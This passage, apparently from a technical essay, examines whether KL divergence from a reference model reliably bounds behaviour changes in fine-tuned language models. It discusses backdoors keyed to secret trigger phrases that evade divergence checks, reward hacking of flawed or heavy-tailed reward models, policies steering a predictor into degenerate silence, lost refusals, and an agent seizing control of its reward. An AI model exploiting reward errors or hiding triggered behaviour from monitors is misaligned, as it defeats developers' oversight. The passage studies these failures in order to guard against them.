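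A limit on how much a behaviour's average rate can change still allows a complete change on a few prompts. If the divergence is 5 nats on one prompt in 1,000 and zero on the rest, the average is 0.005 nats. Pinsker's inequality then limits the change in the average rate to 5 percentage points. On the affected prompt, however, a behaviour with a base rate of 0.7% can become certain. A user who asks that question, or an attacker who has found it, would then get the behaviour every time. A random test set of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no affected prompts, in which case its measured divergence would be zero.

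The average does limit how common such prompts can be. Since KL is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that at most a fraction $\bar K/c$ of the prompts can have a divergence of $c$ nats or more. With an average of 0.005 nats, at most one prompt in 1,000 can reach 5 nats, and at most one in 400 can reach 2.

Real users send a different mix of prompts from the one in a test set. If no kind of prompt is more than 20 times as common in use as in the test set, the average KL in use is at most 20 times the measured average, or 0.1 nats in this example. If users send prompts that the test set could never contain, the measured average gives no such bound. For example, someone could train a model to behave exactly like the reference model unless a prompt contains a secret trigger phrase. Its divergence would be zero on every prompt without the phrase, however it behaved on prompts with it.

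A gap of this kind can also arise without any secret. The KL penalty that Latif and colleagues used applied only to conversations with the safety instruction, not to plain chat. They explain the problem with an approximation for small changes in the weights:

$$\bar K \approx \tfrac12\, u^{\top} F u.$$

Here $u$ is the vector of weight changes, and $F$, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly the outputs on the measured prompts respond to changes in each direction. The weights can move a long way in directions that hardly affect conversations with the safety instruction while adding almost nothing to the divergence, and the formula doesn't limit how much those movements change the outputs in plain chat.

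Even measuring the divergence in plain chat wouldn't have shown how much behaviour had changed. With an average divergence of 1.5 nats on the same harmful prompts, the unsafe rate could have moved from 15.4% to anything between zero and about 93%. It hardly changed, but a large change would have been consistent with the same divergence.

Latif and colleagues also tried limiting changes to the weights directly, which doesn't depend on a choice of prompts. They trained the same model with evolution strategies, a method that tests random changes to the weights and keeps the useful directions. One version also pulled the weights back towards their starting values at every step. The unsafe rate in plain chat was 9.9% with this pull, compared with 13.8% without it. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single training run. Guaranteeing a limit on the unsafe rate would require knowing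 how quickly the rate can change as the weights move, which Latif and colleagues didn't estimate.

### Divergences that give stronger guarantees

KL is a poor guard against rare behaviours because it averages the log-ratio. Limiting the largest log-ratio instead gives a much stronger guarantee. If no response has a log-ratio above $k$ nats, then no response is more than $e^k$ times as likely as before. Adding up the responses that show a behaviour gives

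$$p \le e^k\, b.$$

With $k = 0.1$, a behaviour with a base rate of one in a million can rise to at most 1.1 in a million. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses this bound to limit copying. The reference is a "safe" model trained without the protected work, so it is extremely unlikely to reproduce a long passage from it. A model whose log-ratios relative to the safe model are limited is also very unlikely to reproduce the passage.

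The Rényi divergences lie between the average and the maximum. For an order $\alpha$ above 1, the definition is

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{(\alpha-1)\ell}\big].$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit, it becomes the largest log-ratio. Higher orders give more weight to responses that have become much more likely. The data-processing inequality holds for every order, so we can find the highest possible rate the same way as before.

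| Divergence | Highest rate if this divergence is 0.1 nats, from one in a million | Value for the model whose rate rose to 1.2% |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 11,900 in a million | 0.1 nats |
| Rényi, order 2 | 325 in a million | 5.0 nats |
| Rényi, order 10 | 4.1 in a million | 8.9 nats |
| Largest log-ratio | 1.1 in a million | 9.4 nats |

A monitor that could measure the order-2 divergence would report 5 nats where the KL is 0.1. A cap on the largest log-ratio, though, protects only against increases in a response's probability. In the lost-refusal example, the largest log-ratio is 0.69 because the probability of compliance only doubled. Protecting refusals also requires a minimum log-ratio, so that no response becomes much less likely.

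Total variation distance (TV) limits only the absolute change in a behaviour's probability, so a rare behaviour can still become many times more common. A TV of 0.012 is small by most standards, yet it allows the same rise from one in a million to 1.2%.

No sample can prove that the largest log-ratio is small, since the worst response may not appear in it. A weaker claim is provable. Vyas and colleagues show that KL limits every behaviour in much the same way as the largest log-ratio does, provided that the log-ratio rarely strays far from its average. The useful part of their argument doesn't need the KL at all. For any cap $c$ chosen in advance,

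$$p \le e^c\, b + \Pr_{y\sim\pi}(\ell > c).$$

Responses with log-ratios up to $c$ contribute at most $e^c b$ to a behaviour's rate, and the rest contribute at most their total probability. A developer can estimate that probability from the same log-ratios that k1 averages, by counting how many exceed $c$. If none of 3,000 sampled responses has a log-ratio above 2 nats, the probability is below 0.001 at 95% confidence. The rate of every behaviour on that prompt is then at most $7.4\,b + 0.001$, including behaviours that nobody has thought of.

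Capping the log-ratio works only for models that are close together. In the film-review experiment, the log-ratios averaged 6.7 nats with a standard deviation of 3.3. A cap high enough to cover nearly all responses would have to be around 15 nats, which allows a behaviour to become three million times as likely.

### Enforcing a limit on every prompt

A developer can also limit KL divergence while the model generates text. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) does this with a large "risky" model that has memorised parts of copyrighted books and a small safe model trained on openly licensed text. At each token, the method blends the two models' next-token distributions by a weighted geometric mean. It chooses the weight that keeps the blend as close as possible to the risky model without exceeding a KL budget relative to the safe one. Any unused budget carries over to later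 tokens, and by the chain rule the total KL can't exceed the sum of the original per-token budgets.

The software applies the limit to every prompt it receives, so the guarantee covers prompts that no test set contains, including those with trigger phrases. The strength of the guarantee depends on the size of the limit. He and colleagues tried limits from 0.1 to 20 nats per token for texts of 200 tokens, or 20 to 4,000 nats per response. Even at 20 nats per response, a behaviour that the safe model shows once in 500 million responses could occur every time.

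Long copied passages are a more favourable case. Suppose the safe model would reproduce a particular 50-token passage with probability $e^{-150}$. A KL budget of 20 nats allows the blended model to reproduce it up to 14% of the time. Limiting the largest log-ratio to 20 nats instead would keep the probability below $e^{-130}$, which is practically zero. He and colleagues tested a version that limits the largest log-ratio. It gave a better trade-off between copying and fluency than the KL version, but a worse one between copying and factual accuracy.

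The KL version performed better than its worst-case guarantee suggests. With Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model, some settings removed at least 75% of the excess copying. At the best of these settings, 53% of the factual claims in generated biographies were correct, compared with 9% for the safe model alone, and generation was about 1.1 times slower than with the risky model alone. These measurements cover only the prompts tested, whereas the guarantee covers every prompt.

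Closeness to a reference model is only as reassuring as the reference model's own behaviour. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that even a safe model will reproduce protected text if the prompt contains the text and asks for a copy. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy the limit on the largest log-ratio and still enable verbatim copying. A similar problem appears in safety training. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) compared models trained on safety reasoning with their base models. Measured by average per-token KL, the trained models stayed closer to their base models on unsafe responses than on safe ones, which suggests that the unsafe responses came from behaviour the base models already had.

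### Testing the behaviour itself

All these limits also need the base rate, which developers seldom know for rare behaviours. Suppose 300 responses from the reference model contain no harmful output. The standard way to turn such a count into a limit is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. If none of $n$ independent responses shows the behaviour, the upper end of the interval at confidence level $1-\delta$ is

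$$1 - (\delta/2)^{1/n}.$$

If 300 responses sampled from the original model show no instances of a behaviour, the 95% upper confidence limit on its base rate is 1.2%. With a base rate that high, a KL of exactly 0.1 nats would allow the new model's rate to be as high as 8.8%. Sampling 300 responses from the new model and finding no instances would bring the limit back down to 1.2%, and this doesn't require knowing the KL or the base rate.

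Even when a behaviour's base rate is known to be one in a million, surprisingly few clean responses can limit its new rate as tightly as a KL reading does. An exact KL of 0.1 nats gives the same limit as about 300 clean responses, 0.01 nats the same as about 2,300, and 1.5 nats the same as 25. However, KL covers every behaviour at once, while each direct test covers only the behaviour its classifier detects.

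Direct testing requires a very large sample when the acceptable rate is very low. Showing that a behaviour occurs less than once in a million responses takes about 3.7 million responses in which it never occurs. A sample without harmful responses also gives a lower limit of zero for the rate of harm, so it can't show that a danger exists.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, developed a way to prove that a rare harm is possible. They treat the possible responses to a fixed prompt as a tree in which each branch adds a token. If a partial response is already harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too, so the whole probability of that branch counts towards the harm rate. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful branches found so far gives a lower bound on the harm rate that is certain, rather than 95% likely to hold.

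To find such branches quickly, the search favours partial responses whose internal activations resemble those of known harmful responses. If that resemblance is a poor guide, the search wastes computation, but the bound still holds.

One experiment compared ordinary sampling with a tree search on a prompt asking Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive. Each method could generate 1,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling, at a temperature of 0.8 and choosing among the 10 most likely tokens, found no harmful response, so the Clopper–Pearson interval for the rate of harmful responses ran from zero to 4.9%. The tree search proved that the rate was at least 0.00006%. The combined range, from roughly one in 1.7 million to about one in 20, is very wide, but it excludes zero, and the search also returns the harmful responses it found. The bounds apply only to that prompt and those sampling settings.

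They also depend on the definition of harm, which in this experiment was a list of forbidden ingredients. More sophisticated judges can disagree about the same text. When Latif and colleagues gave one set of responses to three judge models, the judges marked about 23%, 16% and 11% as unsafe. An exact binomial interval doesn't account for this disagreement.

Judging the same responses repeatedly does not replace sampling new ones. With one response per prompt, the GRPO-trained model appeared 3 percentage points less safe than the original in the first run and 5.5 points safer in the second. Repeated judgements of the same saved response were almost always unanimous. Latif and colleagues therefore sampled eight responses per prompt for their main comparison.

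## Can optimisation produce bad behaviour within a small KL budget?

The limits above give the largest change in behaviour that a given divergence permits. When two serving engines differ only by rounding errors, the actual change is usually far smaller, because nothing directs the errors towards harmful behaviour. Training is more dangerous because it favours the changes that gain the most reward per nat of divergence, and the reward is an imperfect measure of what the developer wants.

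For small divergences, a formula captures the difference. Let $s$ be any score for a response, such as a harmfulness grade, with standard deviation $\sigma_s$ under the reference model. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the score and the log-ratio, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s] \approx \rho\, \sigma_s \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

Random drift combines thousands of unrelated changes in wording, so $\rho$ is close to zero for any one score. At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, the log-ratio is the reward divided by β, plus a constant, so $\rho$ is 1 for the reward. With a KL of 0.02 nats, training can raise the average reward by 0.2 standard deviations, whereas drift with a $\rho$ of 0.01 would change it by 0.002. Anything that correlates with the reward changes too, including flattery if the reward model favours it.

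### Choosing the best of n responses

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model requires no training. In best-of-n sampling, the software draws $n$ responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. To find the divergence, rank all possible responses by reward and let $u$, between 0 and 1, be a response's position in the ranking. If no single response is likely, $u$ is uniform under the reference model and has density $n u^{n-1}$ after selection, so

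$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Researchers long treated this formula as the exact KL. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. With two equally likely outputs, the true KL never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. For long responses the formula is usually close, because its error is at most $2n(n-1)$ times the probability of the most likely response.

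The forward KL is at most $n - 1 - \log n$, according to *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), and is far larger:

| n | KL, at most | Forward KL, at most | New rate of a top-ranked output that was one in a million | New rate of a behaviour that filled the bottom half of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 nats | 16 nats | 20 in a million | one in a million |
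| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 992 nats | 0.1% | practically zero |
| 60,000 | 10.0 nats | 59,988 nats | 5.8% | practically zero |

Best-of-$n$ sampling can multiply an output's rate by nearly $n$ but never by more than $n$, because the output has to be among the $n$ draws. It therefore raises the rate of rare outputs less than its KL alone would suggest. Another policy with a KL of 5.9 nats could raise the rate of a one-in-a-million output to 48%.

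Best-of-n sampling has a much larger effect on outputs that the reward model scores low. If the reward model ranks every complying answer above every refusal, best-of-20 sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of 20 drafts, cuts the refusal rate from one half to about one in a million. This produces the lost refusal from the earlier example without any other optimisation.

### How over-optimisation grows with divergence

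Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy is optimised against a flawed reward model. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of the labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

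The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these curves fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods, and $b$ shrinks as the proxy gets larger. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to zero at $d = a/b$, so the whole gain is gone at four times the KL of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n$ = 60,000.

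A KL value that is safe for one method is weak evidence that the same value is safe for another. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score rose and then fell under both methods tested, but at far higher KL with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n sampling. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score instead of KL. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is a poor measure for comparing how much different methods have optimised. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either reward, and a very small but well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially.

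Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning didn't improve the gold score at a given KL. The penalty made the run settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL, much as stopping early would have. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mostly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy trained on comparisons that longer answers won may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score would still raise the expected gold score, though by less than it would without the noise.

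*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods. It fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to them, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score, and the fit had half the error of a quadratic in the KL. Correcting for response length didn't remove the over-optimisation.

The original curves don't tell a developer how much KL a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In their theoretical model, rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the data consist of $M$ comparisons. If a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward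 is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{\mathrm{KL},\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, so a hundred times as many comparisons raise it by about 4.6 nats. In the experiments, the peak gold score did grow roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$ between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, although $\log M$ fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. The formula can't give a budget directly, because nobody knows $p$ for a real model. Like the original curves, it also describes average quality, which can rise while a rare harmful behaviour becomes more common.

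### When the reward has a heavy tail

The bound for normally distributed rewards fails completely if extreme rewards are common enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward as the true utility of a response plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as $t$ grows. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any reward target and any positive KL limit, some policy has an expected proxy reward above the target and a KL below the limit.

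For example, suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. The reference model then produces errors above 1,000,000 once in a trillion responses. Let the new policy do so in 0.1% of its responses, without changing anything else:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx 0.001 \ln\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}} - 0.001 \approx 0.02 \text{ nats}.$$

The expected proxy reward rises by at least 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000, although 99.9% of responses are no better or worse than before. A penalty with β = 0.1 would subtract only 0.002. β would have to be about 50,000 to cancel the gain, and even then rarer, larger errors could increase the penalised reward. If one response in a million has an error above a billion, the gain is still at least 1,000 and the KL is less than 0.00003 nats.

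The theorem carries over to language models because generation only appends tokens and the reward depends only on the finished text.

This strategy doesn't work when rewards have light tails, because reaching more extreme rewards then requires too much KL for the gain in reward. Moving a fixed share of responses beyond $t$ requires KL roughly proportional to the logarithm of how rare such responses were, while the gain is proportional to $t$.

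| Probability that the error exceeds t | KL per unit of reward at t = 10 | KL per unit of reward at t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $1/t^2$ (heavy tail) | 0.46 | 0.014 |
| $e^{-t}$ (borderline) | 1 | 1 |
| about $e^{-t^2/2}$ (normal distribution) | 5 | 500 |

When the reward distribution has a heavy tail, raising the average reward by a given amount takes less KL divergence if the gain comes from outputs with more extreme rewards. With a normal distribution, relying on more extreme rewards takes more KL divergence, and a budget of 0.02 nats can raise the average by at most 0.2 standard deviations.

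Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty makes expected utility grow without limit. This result can fail when error and utility are not independent. For example, if large errors occur only among responses of ordinary quality, selecting for an extreme proxy reward yields ordinary responses, even if every distribution involved is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some such dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall.

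To see whether rewards are heavy-tailed or light-tailed in practice, they examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The rewards looked light-tailed, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Samples of this size can't show what happens once in a billion responses, so they also searched for token sequences that would score highly on Starling. The best one was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would take 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.026. This is the opposite of the heavy-tailed case, though a stronger search might find a better sequence.

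The theorem shows that bad policies exist within a small KL budget, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think a fixed penalty is more likely to let both reward and KL grow, which could still improve the true utility. They are more worried about runs that hold the KL at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Once a policy exploits errors in the reward, it can get more reward at the same KL by exploiting larger errors less often, or by giving up some quality elsewhere. When the expected reward is already huge, giving up quality raises it more than exploiting larger errors less often.

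### When the reference model only imitates people

The reward can also lead a policy into behaviour that no person in the training data would show. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the reference model is usually a prediction of what trusted people would write, and that a policy can be close to this model but far from the people, because KL doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose people never take some action, but the reference model gives it a probability of 0.1% because its training data can't rule the action out. A policy that copies the reference model exactly has zero KL from the model but infinite KL from the people.

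Their main theorem concerns an ideal predictor that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives a program of $L$ bits a prior weight of $2^{-L}$. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts people well. Modify it so that, after some event that has never happened before, it predicts reward-maximising actions instead.
2. Let the modification add $\Delta$ bits. The modified program then has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the prior weight of the original.
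3. Until the event happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data can change their relative weights.
4. When the event happens, the predictor therefore gives reward-maximising behaviour a weight of at least $2^{-\Delta}$. A policy that switches to this behaviour has a KL of at most $\Delta \ln 2$ nats from then on.

If the modification takes 100 bits to describe, the limit is 69 nats for the agent's whole future, whether the agent takes a thousand more actions or a billion. More training data hardly helps, because the limit rises only extremely slowly as the events that remain unprecedented become more complicated to describe.

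The conclusion is alarming only if near-maximal reward is bad for people, for instance because the surest way to get it is to take control of the reward. The agent must also be capable enough to find such a strategy, and the goal and the triggering event must have short descriptions. Nobody can build the ideal predictor, so the result's relevance to language models depends on whether they also give simple behaviours a non-negligible probability in unfamiliar situations.

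Cohen and colleagues tested this with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's, and the agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. Mixtral was also the reference model, and the agent's design prevented it from exceeding a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

The agents, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing. This made the student more likely to say nothing too, and an empty reply from the student earned a neutral reward of 0.5. The first few silences used most of the KL budget, but Mixtral then predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no KL divergence. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the original model's conversations to those of the 10-nat agents 85% of the time, and to those of the 20-nat agents 89% of the time.

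If a policy always shows a behaviour and its KL from the base model is 10 nats, the base model must show that behaviour in at least about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers repeatedly say nothing in reply to a student in that large a share of real conversations. If they are right, the agents diverged more from real people than from the model of those people. When the conversations were made longer under the same total KL budget, the per-token KL fell, but silences became no rarer with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The experiment supports the idea that a policy can steer a predictor into a simple pattern while adding little KL. It doesn't show that reward-maximising behaviour is simple in general, and silence is a mild failure.

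Total variation (TV) distance is easier to estimate reliably than KL, but it is a worse training constraint. With a TV budget of 0.01, the best policy moves 1% of its probability to the reward-maximising actions, even if the reference model would never take them. A KL limit prevents the policy from taking any action that has zero probability under the reference model.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a cautious predictor. It assigns each action the lowest probability found among all plausible explanations of the data, and the remaining probability goes to a request for human help. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, a policy's KL from this predictor is at least as large as its KL from the people being imitated, so a limit on the first also limits the second. Nobody yet knows how to build a version that is practical to compute.

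### Stronger penalties

A penalty on the probability ratio itself, rather than its logarithm, makes large increases much more expensive. The chi-squared divergence of the new model from the reference is

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - 1.$$

In the heavy-tailed example, where the KL was 0.02 nats, this divergence is about one million, so at β = 0.1 the penalty would be 100,000, far more than the gain. The variance of k3 involves the same divergence with the models swapped.

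In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) give a statistical reason for penalising chi-squared divergence from the reference model. A reward model learns from the reference model's responses, and its average error on a new policy's responses grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{1 + \chi^2}$. Penalising chi-squared therefore keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the best policy under their combined chi-squared and KL penalty, with weight $\beta$, makes no response more than about $1 + R/\beta$ times as likely as it was under the reference model. Under KL alone, the limit is $e^{R/\beta}$. At $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, those limits are 21 and 485 million. Their training method, χPO, changes one line of DPO.

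One of their examples shows how much this helps when data are scarce. Suppose the reference model gives a decent answer half the time, an excellent one once in 2,000 responses and a terrible one just as rarely, and all its other answers are worthless. If the preference data contain neither rare answer, the reward model may confuse the two. If it assigns a reward of 1 to the terrible answer and 0.5 to the decent one, and β = 0.05, the best policy under the KL penalty gives the terrible answer 96% of the time, compared with 0.5% under the combined penalty. The combined penalty would also keep the excellent answer rare if the reward model had identified it correctly.

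A chi-squared penalty, like a cap on the largest log-ratio, doesn't protect against lost behaviours. In the lost-refusal example, the chi-squared divergence is only 1. If complying earns a reward of 1, the best policy under a pure chi-squared penalty with β = 0.1 never refuses.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested penalties based on the Rényi divergences, where order 2 corresponds to chi-squared. Open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so Zhang and colleagues created heavy tails by raising each proxy reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking of responses. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and scored it with a stronger reward model. This score rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but typically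 rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. All runs used β = 1, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL, so part of the benefit may come from a stricter constraint. The comparison still suggests that KL is a poor safeguard if rewards become heavy-tailed, as they do under the reward-model attacks that the paper also studied.

### Better rewards and earlier stopping

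*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a stronger KL penalty does not correct a faulty reward, because training still maximises that reward, only within a smaller distance of the reference model.

The simplest correction is to limit the reward for each response. If no reward can exceed 1, moving 0.1% of responses gains at most 0.001, which rules out the heavy-tailed case. But with β = 0.04, a bounded reward can still make a one-in-a-million behaviour almost certain, as the earlier calculation showed. Limits can also distort a goal. Kwa and colleagues describe a trading agent that would treat all very large losses as equally bad.

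A developer can also train several reward models and combine their scores pessimistically, so that uncertain rewards count for less. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the combined reward $-\beta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{-R/\beta}]$, where the average is over the plausible reward models. If two models score a response 10 and 0 and β = 1, the combined reward is 0.69, while the mean is 5. This removes the incentive to exploit one model's error, but not an error that all the models share.

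In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on a pessimistic reward needed no KL penalty, whereas training on the ordinary proxy without one led to reward hacking. A large KL is therefore not always a sign of bad behaviour. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead steers training towards solutions where small changes in the weights have little effect, since the reward model tends to be more accurate there. This worked better than a KL penalty in tests with learned rewards, rule-based mathematics rewards and a language model as judge. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proposes using a limited number of trustworthy labels to repair the proxy before optimisation, and studies which responses to label.

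Early stopping needs no new penalty or reward, but it needs a second measure of quality. The proxy reward and the KL both keep rising after true quality peaks, so a developer who watches only those two can't tell when to stop. Fresh human ratings or a stronger reward model can show when average quality peaks.

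## Do measured divergences track safety changes in fine-tuned models?

In theory, a rare behaviour can change a lot while KL divergence stays small, and an optimiser can find such changes. Most fine-tuning isn't aimed at them, so KL divergence might still be a decent guide in practice. Several groups have compared it with refusals, harmful answers or lost abilities in real models. Within one family of training runs, divergence and damage usually rise together. But models with about the same divergence can differ considerably in safety, and none of the experiments shows how often a low divergence misses a serious change.

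A correlation between KL and the rate of unsafe responses within one family of models is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on one dataset and saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. If KL and the unsafe rate both rise during training, they will correlate with each other across the checkpoints, but also with the step count. KL is useful as a predictor only if it helps forecast how a new model will behave, or how a model will behave on prompts where nobody has tested for harm.

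### Forgetting and lost refusals

The most encouraging result concerns forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found that the amount of forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on prompts from the new task. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning because it tended to find solutions closer to the original model. The researchers measured forgetting on other prompts, so the KL predicted changes beyond the prompts used to measure it. But those changes were in general abilities, which a model can keep while it stops refusing harmful requests.

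In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for safety. They used GRPO to train Mistral and four Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, to respond safely to harmful requests. They then fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for one or two passes through the data at various learning rates. Some runs changed all the weights, and others used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead. The safety score was 1 minus the average harmfulness rating from two automated judges.

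The safety score fell as the per-token KL from the safety-trained model grew, and the larger models kept higher scores. Most runs ended below 0.3 nats per token. In a second set of 48 fine-tuning settings, on GSM8K or the general instruction dataset Alpaca, the per-token KL was mostly between 0.02 and 0.3 nats, which corresponds to a sequence KL of 4 to 60 nats over a 200-token response. Pinsker's inequality does not rule out a complete loss of refusals anywhere in that range, but the observed decline was far more orderly.

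Part of the correlation reflects general damage to the models. At about 0.3 nats per token, the helpfulness score nearly collapsed in every model, so the runs with the highest KL had lost much more than their ability to refuse. KL that high is a good reason to reject a model, but a basic helpfulness test would have led to the same decision.

Below that level, KL tracked even helpfulness less reliably. Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained Mistral model on Alpaca at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The higher rate gave a slightly higher KL and a slightly lower safety score, but a much lower helpfulness score. They point out that the run at the lower rate would have reached the same KL with more steps.

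### Holding the divergence down with a penalty

Varying the KL penalty and measuring how behaviour changes is a better test than comparing finished runs. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this with supervised fine-tuning in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B on mathematics or programming problems, with a reverse KL penalty towards the original model. They then used benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks to measure changes in refusal, truthfulness, bias, willingness to accept correction and other behaviours.

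For each measure, they tested whether the new model was within 5 percentage points of the old one, the margin for treating the two as equivalent. Some results were too uncertain to classify.

| Penalty coefficient β | Average size of change | Measures that shifted, out of 112 | Measures equivalent to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 points | 32 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 points | 33 | 30 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 points | 27 | 35 |
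| 0.50 | 2.29 points | 13 | 46 |

The strongest KL penalty halved the average change, while the weakest made little difference. This is good evidence that limiting KL divergence on ordinary task data can protect unrelated behaviours. However, the comparison is between penalty coefficients, so it doesn't give a KL value below which behaviour is safe.

Elcock and colleagues doubt that stopping training early would work as well as the penalty, because some behaviours had already changed by the time the model had learned the task. If they are right, the penalty did more than slow the training. In one run, accuracy at following formatting instructions had fallen 7.4 points by the first checkpoint tested and 11.8 points by the last.

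Without the KL penalty, about as many alignment measures improved as got worse across the four models in the main comparison. A strong penalty pulled both the improvements and the declines back towards the original model. This makes sense because KL measures distance from the original, but it means that a developer can't conclude from a high KL that a model has become less safe, since it may have become safer.

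Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards also changed the alignment measures less than supervised fine-tuning without a penalty, by an average of 1.53 points compared with 4.96. It shifted only 3 of 60 model-and-measure combinations, while supervised fine-tuning shifted 18 of 60. All three shifts were in Llama3.1-8B, which became better at resisting jailbreaks and endorsed fewer stereotypes. But despite the small average change, that model invented answers about things that don't exist much more often.

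A KL penalty can also limit emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave broadly. In 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models to give bad medical advice while penalising KL from the original model on other subjects. The misbehaviour then stayed largely within medicine. This result supports using KL as a constraint on the prompts it covers. However, the resulting model would have passed a KL check on those other subjects while still giving dangerous medical advice.

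### Readings taken on harmful requests

Measuring KL on harmful requests can reveal a change in refusals that mathematics prompts might miss. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took this measurement after fine-tuning on data with no overtly harmful instructions, which can still weaken refusals. They found that the fine-tuned model still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones internally, but had become more inclined to comply with both.

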